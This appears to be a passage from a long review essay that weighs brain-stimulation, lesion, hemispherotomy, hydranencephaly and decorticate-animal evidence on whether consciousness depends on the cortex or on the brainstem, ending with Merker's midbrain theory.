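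Ultrasound has also altered learning about threats. Meijer (2026) reports that 25 volunteers who received ultrasound targeting the amygdala learned more slowly to expect something unpleasant, and then lost the expectation more readily, as measured by their sweat responses. Targeting the hippocampus in another 25 did not have this effect. The experiment measured only bodily responses and memory of how likely the threat had been, so it doesn't show whether the volunteers felt less afraid, and Inman's results give reason not to infer this from the change in sweating.

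Producing a sensation with ultrasound has proved harder. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of cortical and thalamic somatosensory areas in human*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) stimulated the brain's touch circuits and recorded an EEG response in every volunteer, but not all of them felt something in the hand. Freeman and colleagues note a similar problem in vision. Volunteers in a 2016 study saw light when ultrasound reached the primary visual cortex, but those in a 2023 study saw nothing. Low-intensity ultrasound may not trigger the strong bursts of neural firing that an electrical current does.

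### The pain experiment that would impress Michel

Freeman and colleagues use pain to show why a sensation produced by stimulation is hard to interpret. In their example, pain could arise in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the periaqueductal grey of the midbrain, or only when both are active. The two regions send signals to each other, so exciting either one will affect the other. If a volunteer felt pain whenever ultrasound excited the midbrain, all three possibilities would remain. Researchers would learn more if they could excite one region while suppressing the other, or block the fibres between them, but nobody has yet shown that ultrasound can affect such fibres in people.

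Michel's own test, in which subcortical stimulation restores pain sensation lost through cortical damage, avoids part of this problem because the current could not produce pain by activating the destroyed part of the cortex.

The strength of the result would depend on how much cortex was missing. Pain normally involves several cortical areas, so a patient who had lost one of them to a stroke would still have the others. The current might also revive damaged tissue that had stopped working but not died. To rule this out, researchers would need scans showing what remained of the pain-related areas, and recordings showing that the remainder did not respond when the pain returned. They would also need sham trials, because a patient who hoped to feel something might report it without any stimulation. Even then, the patient would use surviving cortex to recognise and describe the pain, so the experiment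 would show that pain does not need the damaged areas but would leave open whether it needs any cortex.

Researchers would learn much less from a failure. The ultrasound might have suppressed cells it needed to excite, missed a small target in the midbrain or been too weak to produce any sensation. A failure would be evidence against Freeman only if the same settings produced pain in people with an intact cortex.

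## Brain damage and surgical disconnection

Stimulation can show that activity in a structure triggers an experience, but to learn whether experience requires the structure, researchers study people who have lost it. If a patient still has experiences, the structure isn't required, at least in a brain that has had time to adapt. The result is unclear when a patient seems to have no experiences, because the structure may only have enabled experience, or its loss may have disrupted another region, as in Sprague's cats.

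### The hippocampus and the amygdala

In 1980, a viral infection, herpes simplex encephalitis, destroyed large parts of the brain of an American man known as R, or Roger. He lost the whole medial temporal lobe on both sides, including the hippocampi and amygdalae. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes him at age 57. He could barely form new memories and had lost much of his memory of the ten years before his illness, but his intelligence was normal, and he could hold a conversation and answer questions about himself.

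A person can therefore be conscious without a hippocampus. Seizures confined to the hippocampus also often cause no experience, so it is an unlikely source of experience in general. This matters for interpreting the recordings under a flat EEG, where the hippocampus most clearly stayed active.

R's amnesia also shows that having no memory of a period doesn't prove that a person was unconscious during it. The researchers could count on him to forget a recent event within 15 minutes. Anyone who relied on his recall at the end of a day might wrongly conclude that he had experienced almost nothing, and the same mistake is possible with a patient who wakes from a seizure or a cardiac arrest.

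People with damage limited to the amygdala can still panic. A woman known as SM lost both amygdalae to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition. Snakes, horror films and a robbery at knifepoint did not frighten her. Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a brief feeling of suffocation. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), all three gasped, tried to tear off their masks and afterwards described a panic unlike anything they had known. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked.

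The patients showed no sign of fear while they waited for the gas, whereas many of the volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. Feinstein proposes that the amygdala handles threats from the outside world, while signals from inside the body can cause fear by another route. His colleague John Wemmie had expected the patients not to panic, because he had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide. The team also suggested that a healthy amygdala may restrain panic. Three patients are a small sample for that conclusion, although if patients and volunteers were equally prone to panic, there would be only about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked would include all three patients.

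The Psychologist asked whether people who had gone so long without fear could be sure they were feeling it. SM talks about fear appropriately and recognises it in others, so she probably understands the word. The experiment is good evidence that people can feel fear without an amygdala, which fits LeDoux's view of the amygdala as an unconscious threat detector. It does not show where the feeling arises. The university's account lists the brainstem, the diencephalon and the insula as candidates, and the insula is part of the cortex. Giving the gas to someone who had lost both the amygdala and the insula would narrow the list.

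### The insula and the frontal lobes

R's illness also destroyed most of his insula. Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain* reports that he kept about 10% of it and about 1% of his anterior cingulate cortex. He also lost most of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Some researchers had proposed that the insula, which receives signals about the state of the body, creates the "sentient self" or even all human awareness. If that were right, R should have lost his sense of self, and probably much more.

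Philippi and her colleagues gave R several tests. An experimenter pretended to brush something from his nose while marking it with black eye shadow. When R looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he rubbed the mark off at once and wondered aloud how it had got there. He nearly always picked himself out of photographs, though he sometimes failed when the researchers cropped away his hair and clothes. He felt more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When a box moved around a computer screen, he could tell whether he or the program was controlling it.

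These abilities involve more than simple experience, and R probably would not have kept them if the destroyed areas were necessary for being conscious at all. Pain is a more direct test of feeling. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports that a patient with this kind of damage was still aware of pain as an emotion. Freeman's group had suggested that pain might arise in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the midbrain, or only when both are active. This patient felt pain with almost no anterior cingulate cortex, which counts against the first and third possibilities. The midbrain remains a candidate, but so do other cortical areas that respond to pain, such as the somatosensory cortex.

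Philippi and colleagues think that self-awareness emerges from interactions between the brainstem, the thalamus and the cortex near the back of the midline. R's illness largely spared all of these, along with most of his occipital and parietal lobes. A corticalist can therefore attribute his experiences to the surviving cortex, and a supporter of integrated information theory can add that he kept most of the "hot zone". He also had about 30 years to adapt, and the small remnants of his insula may still have functioned. His case is a serious problem for anyone who locates consciousness in the insula or the anterior cingulate, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could be conscious without any cortex.

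### Losing half the cortex

People can lose far more cortex than R did. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* (Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi, 2019) cites cases in which patients remained conscious after losing large parts of the frontal lobes or an entire hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) gives intelligence scores for 22 people who had lost the use of one hemisphere through such surgery. The scores ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. The woman who scored 102 had her operation at age ten.

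Many of these patients had a damaged hemisphere from birth, so the healthy one could take over functions early. The healthy hemisphere can take over less in adults, but they remain conscious too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres because of a massive stroke in middle age. Networks in his remaining hemisphere that are normally fairly separate had become more strongly connected to one another.

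Either hemisphere alone is evidently enough for conscious experience. But half a cortex still contains billions of neurons and a version of nearly every cortical area, so these patients do not show that anything simpler would suffice.

If one cortical area were essential for consciousness, damage there should cause unconsciousness more reliably than damage elsewhere. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares the cortical injuries of 16 people who lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 who lost it briefly and 64 who did not lose it. No single location was associated with losing consciousness. The researchers then used brain scans of 1,000 other people to see how activity in each injured area normally relates to activity elsewhere in the brain. Injuries were more likely to cause unconsciousness if they were in areas whose activity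 tends to fall when activity in the upper rear part of the brainstem rises, and to rise when it falls.

Subcorticalists may welcome the result because it suggests that a cortical injury abolishes consciousness by disturbing the brainstem. Corticalists can reply that consciousness is lost because the disturbed brainstem no longer keeps the rest of the cortex awake. The method infers the connections from other people's brains, and nobody measured what happened in the patients' own brainstems when they lost consciousness.

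### Small brainstem lesions that cause coma

*A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) states that the upper brainstem tegmentum is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma. The tegmentum is the core of the brainstem, behind the large fibre bundles that carry commands for movement.

In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) mapped the damage in 47 brainstem stroke patients, nine of whom had been in a coma.

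| Outcome | Patients | Site of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No coma | 29 | Outside the tegmentum |
| No coma | 9 | A very small part of the tegmentum, on one side |
| Coma | 4 | Tegmentum of the pons only |
| Coma | 5 | Tegmentum of the upper pons and the midbrain |

Seven of the nine coma patients had damage on both sides. Four had damage to the pons alone, so coma does not require an injury to the midbrain. The damage overlapped most in an area that contains several groups of cells, including the locus coeruleus, the raphe nuclei and the parabrachial nucleus.

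*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, 2016) compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. The comparison matters because strokes follow the blood vessels, so they often damage some places whether or not those places are involved in coma. Only a small region in the upper pons, towards the back and side, was significantly associated with coma.

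In healthy people, activity in this region rises and falls with activity in two areas of cortex, the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate. The connection between those two areas was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness, and Fischer's team suggested that the three regions may together help maintain consciousness. R lost nearly all of both cortical areas and remained awake and aware, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this idea. The two areas may respond to the brainstem's arousal signals, or contribute to alertness, without being necessary for wakefulness or experience.

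Researchers still do not know which cells in the pons matter. The parabrachial nucleus is a leading candidate, because a toxin that destroyed much of it and its surroundings put rats into a coma. But Grady and colleagues note that other scientists have destroyed the nucleus on both sides to study taste and breathing, and none reported coma. Experiments on chemical messengers have also been inconclusive, because noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine, acetylcholine and several others all promote wakefulness, but animals stay awake when any single one is missing.

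### The thalamus and maps of the arousal network

Grady and colleagues think the effects of thalamic damage are evidence against the decades-old assumption that the brainstem keeps the cortex awake through the thalamus. Strokes confined to the thalamus did not abolish wakefulness, and the patients with thalamic strokes who fell into a coma also had damage to the midbrain and pons. Cats that had lost almost the entire thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days, although their EEG took ten days to look normal again. Rats with nearly as much damage slept and woke for normal lengths of time.

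These animals were awake, but wakefulness is only the level of consciousness in its most basic sense, and nobody could ask them what they experienced. Grady and colleagues think that connections between the thalamus and cortex are important for the contents of consciousness. An animal without a thalamus might therefore be awake with very little to be conscious of. The result still rules out the simplest explanation of the experiments in which stimulating the central thalamus woke anaesthetised monkeys, because it shows that the brain can also wake up without the central thalamus.

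Different parts of the thalamus may also have different functions. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* links separate thalamic regions to loss of consciousness under drugs and after injury. Studies that treat the thalamus as a single unit could miss these differences.

*Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* summarises recent work mapping the routes that arousal signals take. Edlow and colleagues traced these pathways in detail in human brains after death. Snider and colleagues scanned living patients with a method that follows nerve fibres, and found about 20% fewer connections from the brainstem tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain in people in a coma. This loss is modest for such a severe condition, so the remaining connections may not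 work properly, or a few of the missing ones may matter a great deal.

Coma may also depend on a combination of injuries. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* reports that, in patients with severe head injuries, the pattern of tiny bleeds across several arousal nuclei was related to whether they regained consciousness. In an animal model, researchers cut off the blood supply to part of the tegmentum while leaving the cortex and thalamus unharmed. As the animals began to recover, the surviving parts of the subcortical network became more strongly connected. The arousal system evidently has some redundancy, which would help explain why scientists have struggled to find one indispensable group of cells.

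### Why coma fits both views

Both views predict coma after a stroke in the tegmentum. The stroke may remove a condition that enables experience, as corticalists think, or it may damage the system that generates experience or cut that system off from its main inputs.

The two explanations overlap closely at the parabrachial nucleus. Grady and colleagues discuss it as a possible source of wakefulness. Philippi and colleagues include it, with the periaqueductal grey, in a proposed basis for "primordial feelings" of the living body. They distinguish these nuclei from the classical arousal system, but a single stroke can damage both. A patient with parabrachial damage could be in a coma because the cortex has lost its arousal signal, because the source of these feelings is damaged, or both.

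The physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats and found that their EEG changed to the large, slow waves of sleep. When later researchers kept such cats alive longer, some regained a faster, wake-like EEG and a daily rhythm within a month. People who survive a coma caused by a brainstem stroke often recover in a similar way. The cortex can apparently recover a waking pattern of activity without most of the brainstem, which is easier to explain if the brainstem provides support that other structures can partly replace.

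This does not show that the cats were conscious. A wake-like EEG is an imperfect sign of awareness, and the cut prevented the forebrain from controlling most of the body, so behaviour could not provide better evidence. The cut also left the hypothalamus and thalamus attached to the cortex. Merker's proposed system includes parts of both, so a subcorticalist could say that the surviving part of the system had recovered.

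### The vegetative state

The opposite kind of damage would spare the brainstem and destroy the cortex. Corticalists have often treated the vegetative state as an example. *Different diseases, same circuits* defines it as wakefulness without awareness. The patient's eyes open and close in a cycle of sleep and waking, but nothing the patient does appears deliberate. A patient in a coma cannot be roused. Patients in a minimally conscious state show intermittent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

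Lack of oxygen or a violent blow to the head can cause widespread damage to the cortex and its connections. The brainstem continues to regulate breathing and waking, yet the patient shows no awareness. If the brainstem alone could produce experience, one might expect these patients to show some sign of it, such as pleasure or distress in response to what happens around them.

Merker objects that such damage also disrupts the brainstem. It can do so directly, since the blow or the lack of oxygen affects the whole brain. It can also do so indirectly, because the cortex sends many fibres to the brainstem, which may not work normally after suddenly losing them. Sprague's cats are an example of the indirect effect.

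There is good evidence that the damage is rarely limited to the cortex. Lutkenhoff (2015) compared brain scans of 143 patients with disorders of consciousness and 96 healthy volunteers, and found that the patients had lost tissue in every deep region measured, including the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the brainstem. *The Vegetative State and Stem Cells* reports that autopsies of vegetative patients commonly find widespread cell death in the thalamus, but not always throughout the neocortex. So in some patients the cortex is largely present but has lost its connections.

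Merker's objection means that the vegetative state is not a clean test of what the brainstem can do. But it does not establish that a healthy brainstem would have kept the patients conscious. Shrinkage on a scan does not show which functions have failed, and these patients' brainstems still maintain cycles of waking and sleep. Subcorticalists still have to identify which part of the brainstem has stopped working, and find that it works better in patients who show signs of feeling.

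The diagnosis is also less secure than the argument assumes, because it rests on behaviour. Bodien and colleagues found that a quarter of the patients who did not visibly respond to commands could follow them mentally. Resting brain activity can look normal despite the diagnosis, and this may be misleading or may be a sign of consciousness. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* describes a study of 32 patients in which some with a vegetative diagnosis had well-preserved networks of alpha waves, and one patient's networks resembled those of healthy people.

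These findings give subcorticalists little direct support. Following commands covertly takes a good deal of working cortex, so patients who can do it show that some people with the diagnosis are conscious in the ordinary, cortical way. The most important patients for the dispute are those whose brainstem still works but whose cortex does not, and the test cannot detect any experience they might have.

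### A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgery can create the reverse condition, a large area of living human cortex cut off from the brainstem and thalamus. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the diseased hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the brainstem. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. It can no longer receive signals from the senses, except sometimes from the nose, and it cannot move the body.

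Hemispherotomy goes further than split-brain surgery, which cuts the connection between the hemispheres but leaves each attached to the brainstem and the body. Afterwards the patient is awake and talks, using the connected hemisphere, and knows nothing about what happens in the other. Some researchers have asked whether the isolated tissue could be an "island of awareness", which has experiences but receives no input from the world and cannot express anything to it. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* quotes the epilepsy researcher Theodor Rüber, who imagines that any such experience would "feel, maybe, like dreaming".

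In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined EEGs recorded from ten awake children before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one side in the other three. The team excluded any stretch of recording that contained epileptic discharges.

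The team's main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the EEG falls from slow waves to fast ones. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, then roughly

log P(f) = c + β log f,

where c is a constant and β, the exponent, is the slope of the line. The slope is negative because slow waves are stronger. When a person falls asleep or goes under an anaesthetic, power shifts towards the slow waves and β becomes more negative. The measure has the advantage that it depends on the balance between slow and fast waves and not on their absolute size, which could change simply because a damaged hemisphere contains less tissue.

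After surgery, the exponent on the isolated side became more negative in all ten children. In nine of them it was outside the range of 44 healthy awake children, and on average it fell between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Activity in the connected hemisphere still resembled wakefulness. Since that hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other one but kept those to the thalamus and brainstem, the team concluded that the slow waves came mainly from the loss of subcortical input.

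The isolated cortex was not simply asleep, however.

| Feature of the EEG | Healthy child awake | Healthy child in deeper non-REM sleep | Isolated cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent | Least negative | Much more negative | About the same as in sleep |
| Size of slow waves | Small | Largest | In between |
| Length of each slow wave | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Sleep spindles (short bursts of faster waves) | None | Present | None |

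The thalamus generates spindles and helps cortical neurons synchronize, so its absence probably explains most of the differences. Researchers had seen similar slow waves in slabs of animal cortex and in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish. Cortex seems to produce these waves by default when nothing else drives it. Nobody had shown that the pattern could last for years in a person.

### Networks that survive disconnection

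Brain scans give a different impression. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports the first such study, of two children. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was low, but activity in areas that normally work together still rose and fell together. A computer program trained on scans of patients with disorders of consciousness matched this pattern to the minimally conscious state.

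Bauer and colleagues scanned 26 people after a hemispherotomy, in some cases almost 20 years later, and compared them with 24 healthy volunteers. They focused on the default-mode network, a set of areas along the midline and in the parietal lobe that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. They could analyse the isolated hemisphere in only eight people, because the original disease had destroyed too much of the network in the others. In those eight, the areas of the network were as strongly linked as in the volunteers.

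In a healthy brain, some regions become less active when the default-mode network becomes more active, but this opposition was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness also weaken it, so Bauer's team suggested that the isolated tissue, if conscious at all, is probably less conscious than an awake brain.

fMRI has particular weaknesses here. It follows blood, and an isolated hemisphere still shares its circulation with the rest of the brain. In one of the two children in the earlier study, the isolated cortex seemed to be connected to the cerebellum, although no nerve fibres could have linked them, and the researchers attributed this to the blood vessels. Bauer and colleagues also had to blur their images slightly to analyse them, so signals could have leaked across the midline, where much of the default-mode network lies. They found no significant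 correlation between the two hemispheres, which suggests that leakage was not a large part of the result.

### Whether the tissue is an island of awareness

The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because default-mode connections can persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma. A hemisphere could therefore keep its networks while producing slow waves and lacking awareness. Bauer and colleagues accept this, and regard the default-mode network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Even its necessity is open to doubt, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network in people who are having vivid experiences, as Colombo and colleagues note.

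The slow waves are better evidence because they reflect moments when cortical neurons fall silent together, interrupting the complex exchange of signals that is essential to consciousness according to several theories. But people sometimes report experiences from states with prominent slow waves. In a large survey of studies that woke sleepers from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, about 30% of awakenings produced a report of experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while plainly awake and conscious. Marcello Massimini, who led the EEG study, told Scientific American that using slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness is "not watertight".

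The type of slow wave may matter. In sleepers, large, steep waves that spread widely are associated with dreaming, while small, shallow, local ones predict that the sleeper will report nothing. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the second type, though 19 scalp electrodes are too few to be sure. They could also miss a small patch of more active tissue. The one relevant recording from inside the skull, taken from a surgically isolated part of a frontal lobe, instead showed burst suppression, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia.

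The isolated hemisphere most likely has little or no experience, which is also the interpretation that Anil Seth, who co-authored the EEG study, considers most sensible. This would not decide between corticalists and subcorticalists, because corticalists can say that the cortex has lost the arousal it needs, and subcorticalists can say that it has lost the source of experience. A conscious hemisphere would be much more informative, because it would show that cortex can sustain experience without a connection to the brainstem. Merker and Solms would then have to give up the idea that the brainstem supplies something essential.

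As a further test, both research groups suggest sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measuring how complex the EEG response is. The response is typically complex in a conscious brain and simple in an unconscious one, even in some cases where slow waves are present. Researchers have calibrated the method on people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious, which an isolated hemisphere can never do. A complex response from an isolated hemisphere would make an island of awareness much more plausible, but applying the test there assumes that the relation between complexity and experience still holds in tissue cut off from the body, senses and thalamus.

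The same difficulty arises with brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Most researchers think organoids are nowhere near conscious. One reason some give is that an organoid has never had a body or any contact with the world. This argument does not apply to a disconnected hemisphere, which was part of a child's brain for years before the operation.

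## Children and animals without a cortex

Children with hydranencephaly have little or no cortex, but their brainstem is still connected to the senses and the body. Their condition is nearly the reverse of an isolated hemisphere, which is cortex without a brainstem. Subcorticalists rely heavily on evidence from these children, and from rats and cats whose cortex experimenters have removed. Many of the children smile and cry, and many of the animals play, mate and learn, but none of them can say whether they feel anything when they do so.

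### What hydranencephaly destroys

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, for example because of a stroke. The dead tissue breaks down, and fluid replaces it inside a skull of normal shape. Merker distinguishes the condition from hydrocephalus, in which a build-up of fluid squeezes and distorts the cortex but does not remove it.

The damage usually affects tissue supplied by the arteries to the front and middle of the hemispheres. Tissue that depends on the arteries at the back often survives, including parts of the visual cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe and strips along the midline that can reach into the frontal lobe. These remnants may not work. The loss of nerve fibres can cut them off from the thalamus, and autopsies have sometimes found scarring in place of normal cortex. A scan can therefore show that some cortex is present without showing that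 it works.

A newborn with hydranencephaly may seem healthy, and doctors sometimes make the diagnosis only months later, when the baby fails to develop normally. Most of these children develop severe movement problems, and many have seizures or trouble controlling their body temperature. Merker argues that doctors mainly see them during the medical emergencies of the first year, and so underestimate what they can do.

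Researchers disagree about how long the children live. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) state that most die in infancy. For *Consciousness without cortex: a hydranencephaly family survey*, Aleman and Merker (2014) collected dates of birth and death for 357 people with the diagnosis and found that a small, fairly constant share died at each age. The oldest was 35. These figures came from a support group and may overstate survival, because parents whose baby died within days were probably less likely to join.

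### Four children and a week at Disney World

Doctors have often classed these children as vegetative because of what is missing from their brains. Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999) challenged this practice in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, which described four children whose carers had bonded with them and raised them in a fairly normal way. Their neurologists had been certain they would remain vegetative. According to Coppola's summary of the cases, the children could tell toys apart and play with them, preferred some kinds of music to others and became anxious around strangers. The team also reported that the children had a sense that hidden objects still exist and showed a basic form of empathy.

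Shewmon and colleagues called the vegetative diagnosis a self-fulfilling prophecy. If carers believe a child has no experiences, they may not talk or play with the child, who then develops even less. This is plausible, but all four children had small remnants of cortex, and four children with unusually devoted carers cannot show what is typical.

To study a different group of children, Merker joined an online support group in February 2003, read more than 26,000 messages between parents and carers, and saved about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five families, whose children were aged ten months to five years, and recorded four hours of video. The children turned towards sounds, smiled and laughed, and arched their backs or cried when something upset them. When a familiar adult built up a game, the child could go from smiling to giggling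 to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys, apparently because they had learned what would happen.

These observations are good evidence that not all such children are unresponsive. But Key and colleagues point out that Merker did not analyse scans of the five children's brains or measure their sensory abilities and behaviour. His account therefore doesn't show how the children's abilities related to the amount of cortex they had.

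Coppola found a few more extreme cases. Neuroradiologists judged that one three-year-old girl had no cerebral cortex. Her clinicians told him that she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with her mother with some intention, and one said she "definitely felt emotions". She seemed to feel pain but did not locate its source. Her EEG was slow and flattened but not silent. The remaining activity may have spread from structures below the cortex or come from a remnant too small to see on the scan. The case is the closest in the literature to a responsive child with no cortex, but much of the evidence comes from private messages from clinicians. A postmortem examination found no neocortex in another child. That child had shown some learning and had turned its head and made sounds in apparent discomfort, but was in a vegetative state.

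### What 108 carers reported

Aleman, who founded the support group, ran a larger survey online between March 2006 and May 2007. It drew 108 carers from forums that then had about 200 families. Most of its 408 questions concerned health and practical care, and 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious. Most questions received about 90 answers.

| Question about the child | Yes | No | Other |
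|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of surroundings? | 81% | 19% | – |
| Can hear? | 93% | 0% | 7% don't know |
| Can see? | 31% | 30% | 39% sometimes |
| Knows immediate family? | 91% | 9% | – |
| Feels pain? | 96% | 4% | – |
| Smiles? | 89% | 11% | – |
| Understands what people say? | 38% | 62% | – |
| Can make choices? | 27% | 73% | – |
| Ever turned to or touched a part of the body that hurt? | 9% | 91% | – |

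Aleman and Merker treated an answer as typical of the condition only if it led the opposite answer by at least 50 percentage points. From such answers they described a child who hears well but sees poorly, recognises familiar voices, tells family from strangers, and smiles and cries in response to events. They concluded that such a child is not vegetative. They did not apply the rule consistently, since their description also says the child responds to his or her own name, and only 66% of carers reported this.

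Parents might overestimate their child's abilities, but Aleman and Merker reply that the carers often gave disappointing answers. Almost three-quarters said their child did not give hugs or kisses, and 87% had never seen the child peer around an obstacle to look at something. Nearly all believed their child felt pain, yet 91% had never seen the child touch or turn to the place that hurt.

This is a good reason to think that the carers did not simply invent behaviour, but a weaker reason to trust their interpretation of what they saw. A parent can honestly deny that a child gives hugs and still read too much into a smile. Of the 85 carers who explained how their child showed pain, 70 mentioned some form of crying, so the 96% who reported pain were mostly inferring it from cries. The survey also had no scans to show how much cortex each child had, and the carers who volunteered may have had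 more responsive children than those who did not.

The inference matters for the children's treatment. Merker writes that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. Doctors do not have to settle the dispute about consciousness before giving pain relief, because withholding it from a child who can suffer is a far worse mistake than carefully giving it to one who cannot.

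### Rats, cats and monkeys after surgery

In animals, experimenters can choose how much cortex to remove and when. They have removed it from rats soon after birth or in adulthood, let the animals recover, and compared them with intact rats. Merker relies mainly on a 1990 review of this work by Ian Whishaw. In an ordinary cage, a casual observer would not tell the operated rats from intact ones. They walk, climb, swim, groom, eat and defend themselves, and both sexes can mate. Females operated on as newborns can raise young, though less well than intact females.

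Rats without a cortex play almost the same way as intact rats. They also learn some things easily. In a 1981 study, Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw found that they quickly learned to avoid a source of electric shocks. Unlike intact rats, they did not bury the source in sawdust, perhaps because their movements were impaired.

Rats whose cortex has been removed don't hoard food, control their tongue and jaws poorly, and fail at more complex learning. They can find their way by landmarks but have trouble with tasks that require a more abstract grasp of where things are. Cats without a cortex differ more from normal cats as they get older, especially in social behaviour. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can still learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

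These animals still have the thalamus and much of the basal ganglia, so experiments on what they can do without a cortex don't show how much the upper brainstem can do alone. Merker acknowledges that some of the preserved behaviour depends on the basal ganglia and the basal forebrain.

Monkeys fare much worse without a cortex. Coppola describes experiments from 1914 in which Johann Karplus and Alois Kreidl removed the two hemispheres in separate operations. Seven monkeys survived more than a day after the second operation, but only one recovered substantially. Some seemed to cycle between sleep and waking, pulled themselves upright on the cage bars and gave what the experimenters called cries of pain, but their faces were often expressionless. One that moved around its whole cage could not feed itself. The surgery sometimes left small pieces of cortex behind, and in one monkey it also removed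 part of the basal ganglia. Most of the animals had little time to recover, so their poor condition may partly reflect shock to the rest of the brain.

Later experiments also suggest that primates depend more on their cortex than rats do. Key and colleagues cite a study in which monkeys became blind when experimenters removed large parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex, even though the visual cortex was intact. They began to recover visual behaviour within months, but a larger removal that included the lower frontal cortex caused permanent blindness. We may therefore learn little from rats about what a human brainstem can do.

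### A problem for the mammals-only view

The rat experiments are also evidence against some people's view that mammals in general are conscious because they have a cortex and that other vertebrates are not because they lack one. This is true whether or not a rat without a cortex has experiences.

If a rat without a cortex has experiences, its consciousness depends on other structures, most likely in the midbrain. Fish and reptiles have similar structures, so they could well be conscious too. If the rat has no experiences, then rats can mate, play, find their way around and learn to avoid shocks without consciousness. The same behaviour in an intact rat is then much weaker evidence of consciousness, which may be limited to primates or an even smaller group. The experiments therefore favour either a wide or a narrow distribution of consciousness over one that includes all mammals and no other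 animals.

Someone who holds the mammals-only view can reply that intact rats may use the cortex, and have experiences, when they do things that operated rats manage by other means. Some evidence supports this reply. Damage limited to the anterior cingulate cortex can impair a rat's response to pain, although rats that have lost the entire cortex still learn to avoid shocks. Intact rats apparently use the cortex in dealing with pain, and other structures may take over when the whole cortex is gone. The similarity between the rat and human cortex is also a reason, independent of behaviour, to think that intact rats are conscious. The argument therefore lowers the probability of the mammals-only view but does not refute it.

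People may also have two sources of experience, one in the cortex and an older one in the midbrain. If the older source had little access to memory and language, nobody could report what it produced.

### Merker's theory of what consciousness is for

Merker's theory starts from the problem of deciding what to do next, which every mobile animal faces. The animal has to weigh what is around it, what its body can do from its current position, and which of its needs is most urgent. Each of these affects the others. A hungry animal may do better to eat a small fruit within reach than to climb for a larger one, unless it is already in the tree. Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle", and argues that a brain can choose faster and better if it combines all three kinds of information in one place.

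Merker thinks this happens in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus there contains layered maps of what the animal sees, hears and feels on its skin. The hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey supply information about needs and motives, and the substantia nigra about possible actions. He also suggests that the zona incerta, a region below the thalamus with connections to about 50 other structures, helps select among the options.

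Merker also argues from anatomy. All the nerve cells that directly drive muscles lie in the midbrain or below it, so the cortex can influence behaviour only through signals that pass through a narrow stretch of brain where the midbrain joins the structures above. He sees this as a natural place to reduce a vast amount of information to one decision at a time. His proposal updates Penfield and Jasper's centrencephalic hypothesis.

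According to Merker, the midbrain combines the information by running a simulation in which a model of the body moves around in a model of a stable world. The simulation has a single point of view, which people experience as lying behind the bridge of the nose, and needs appear in it as feelings. In his example, breathing is automatic and unnoticed until blood gases reach dangerous levels. The person then has to do something, such as clear a blocked airway, and feels a violent urge for air. This fits the panic that Feinstein's patients felt after breathing carbon dioxide, although they still had most of their cortex.

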